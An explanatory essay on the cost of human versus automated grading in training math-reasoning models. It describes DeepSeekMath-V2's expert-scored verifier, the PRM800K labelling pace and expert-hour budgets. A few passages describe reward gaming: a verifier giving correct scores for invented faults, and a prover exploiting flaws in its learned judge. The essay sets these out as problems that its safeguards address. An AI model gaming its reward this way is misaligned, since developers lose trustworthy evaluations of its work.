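If developers replaced human graders with answer keys to save money, they should still pay people to judge work that has no answer key. DeepSeek did so within a year of publishing its R1 results. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), it collected 17,503 competition problems that called for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound reasoning with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

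Scoring one proof for every problem would take about 6,400 hours at 22 minutes per verdict, the upper estimate from the study by Dekoninck and colleagues. At $50 to $100 an hour, wages would total $320,000 to $640,000. Scoring only a sample would cost less, unless the experts worked more slowly.

Shao and colleagues used the scores to train a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. The verifier's reward was

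**1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|**

provided that it followed the required format. If an expert gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, for example, the verifier earned 0.5.

The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving the right score for an invented reason. If a proof deserved 0 because its argument was circular, for example, the verifier could give it 0 for an arithmetic mistake that wasn't there. The researchers therefore had experts score the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a model to judge whether the faults an analysis described were real and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

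The experts gave each proof a single score instead of grading its steps, but by judging the analyses they also taught the verifier to identify specific faults. Shao and colleagues note that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch. This approach gave them some of the information in a step label for less work, although they don't compare the costs of the two methods.

People did less of the labelling as training went on. At first, the verifier produced several analyses of each new proof to help human reviewers find faults. Later, models also checked the reported faults. If they confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed none of the reported faults, it received 1. The team could discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

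Repeated readings help because different readings may catch different faults. If each reading has a 30% chance of catching a given fault, eight independent readings have a 94% chance of catching it at least once. The real figure would be lower if the readings tended to miss the same faults. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and in quality checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

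Another model then learned to write proofs, with the verifier's scores as its main reward. Using a lot of computation at test time, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, so the results were not merely due to the model exploiting flaws in its verifier.

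This result weakens the objection that *DeepSeek-R1* raises to learned judges. DeepSeek trained a model against a learned judge and got excellent results, although it had to keep retraining the judge as the proofs improved. The result also partly confirms the prediction about human grading, because DeepSeek paid people to grade when it had no answer key, but replaced them once a model could do it.

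The later LeanPRM project avoided human labels from the start by using formal proofs that a program could check. The most important tests of proofs in ordinary language still depend on human judgement. Pandit and colleagues note that when AI systems reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems, human experts judged their proofs step by step.

### What the same expert hour could buy

Cost still matters as expert budgets rise, because experts can't spend the hours they use for step grading on other work. At the recorded PRM800K pace, a grader could label about 26 competition solutions in two hours. The experts in OpenAI's PhD-level project took about two hours to answer one question, and OpenAI could use a checkable answer to grade any number of attempts.

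The difference is greatest for hard problems. Even a $2,000 task costs no more than step-grading about 16 olympiad solutions, the number of attempts R1-Zero made at a question in a single group. A step-graded solution may teach a model more than a program-checked one, but even if it taught 16 times as much, the task would be the better purchase after about 250 attempts. This assumes that a program can grade the task reliably, which is rarely true of a proof.

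AI labs will pay high wages when they expect the work to be worth it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates for lawyers several times those for mathematicians. So the hourly wage matters less than how much useful training each hour provides.

Reinforcement learning also needs more judgements than people could reasonably supply. At the pace recorded for PRM800K, grading all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's solutions would take about 411,000 hours and cost $10 million to $21 million at $25 to $50 an hour. If 512 people each graded one solution per training step, they would need 33 days of continuous work. Covering those shifts would require about 3,400 graders working 25 hours a week.

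These figures are probably far too low. A 6,100-token solution is about 12 times as long as the 500-token solution in the earlier rollout example. If grading time grew in proportion to length, wages would reach $125 million to $250 million and the work would take more than a year instead of 33 days.

A PRM avoids most of this work by learning from a limited number of human labels and then grading new solutions itself. The developer then needs only enough fresh labels to correct the PRM when the model finds ways to exploit it. Grading 1% of R1-Zero's solutions by hand would cost $100,000 to $200,000 at the PRM800K pace, or $1.3 million to $2.5 million if each solution took 12 times as long to grade. A large laboratory could afford either amount, but 1% might not be enough, and training might have to pause while people finished grading.
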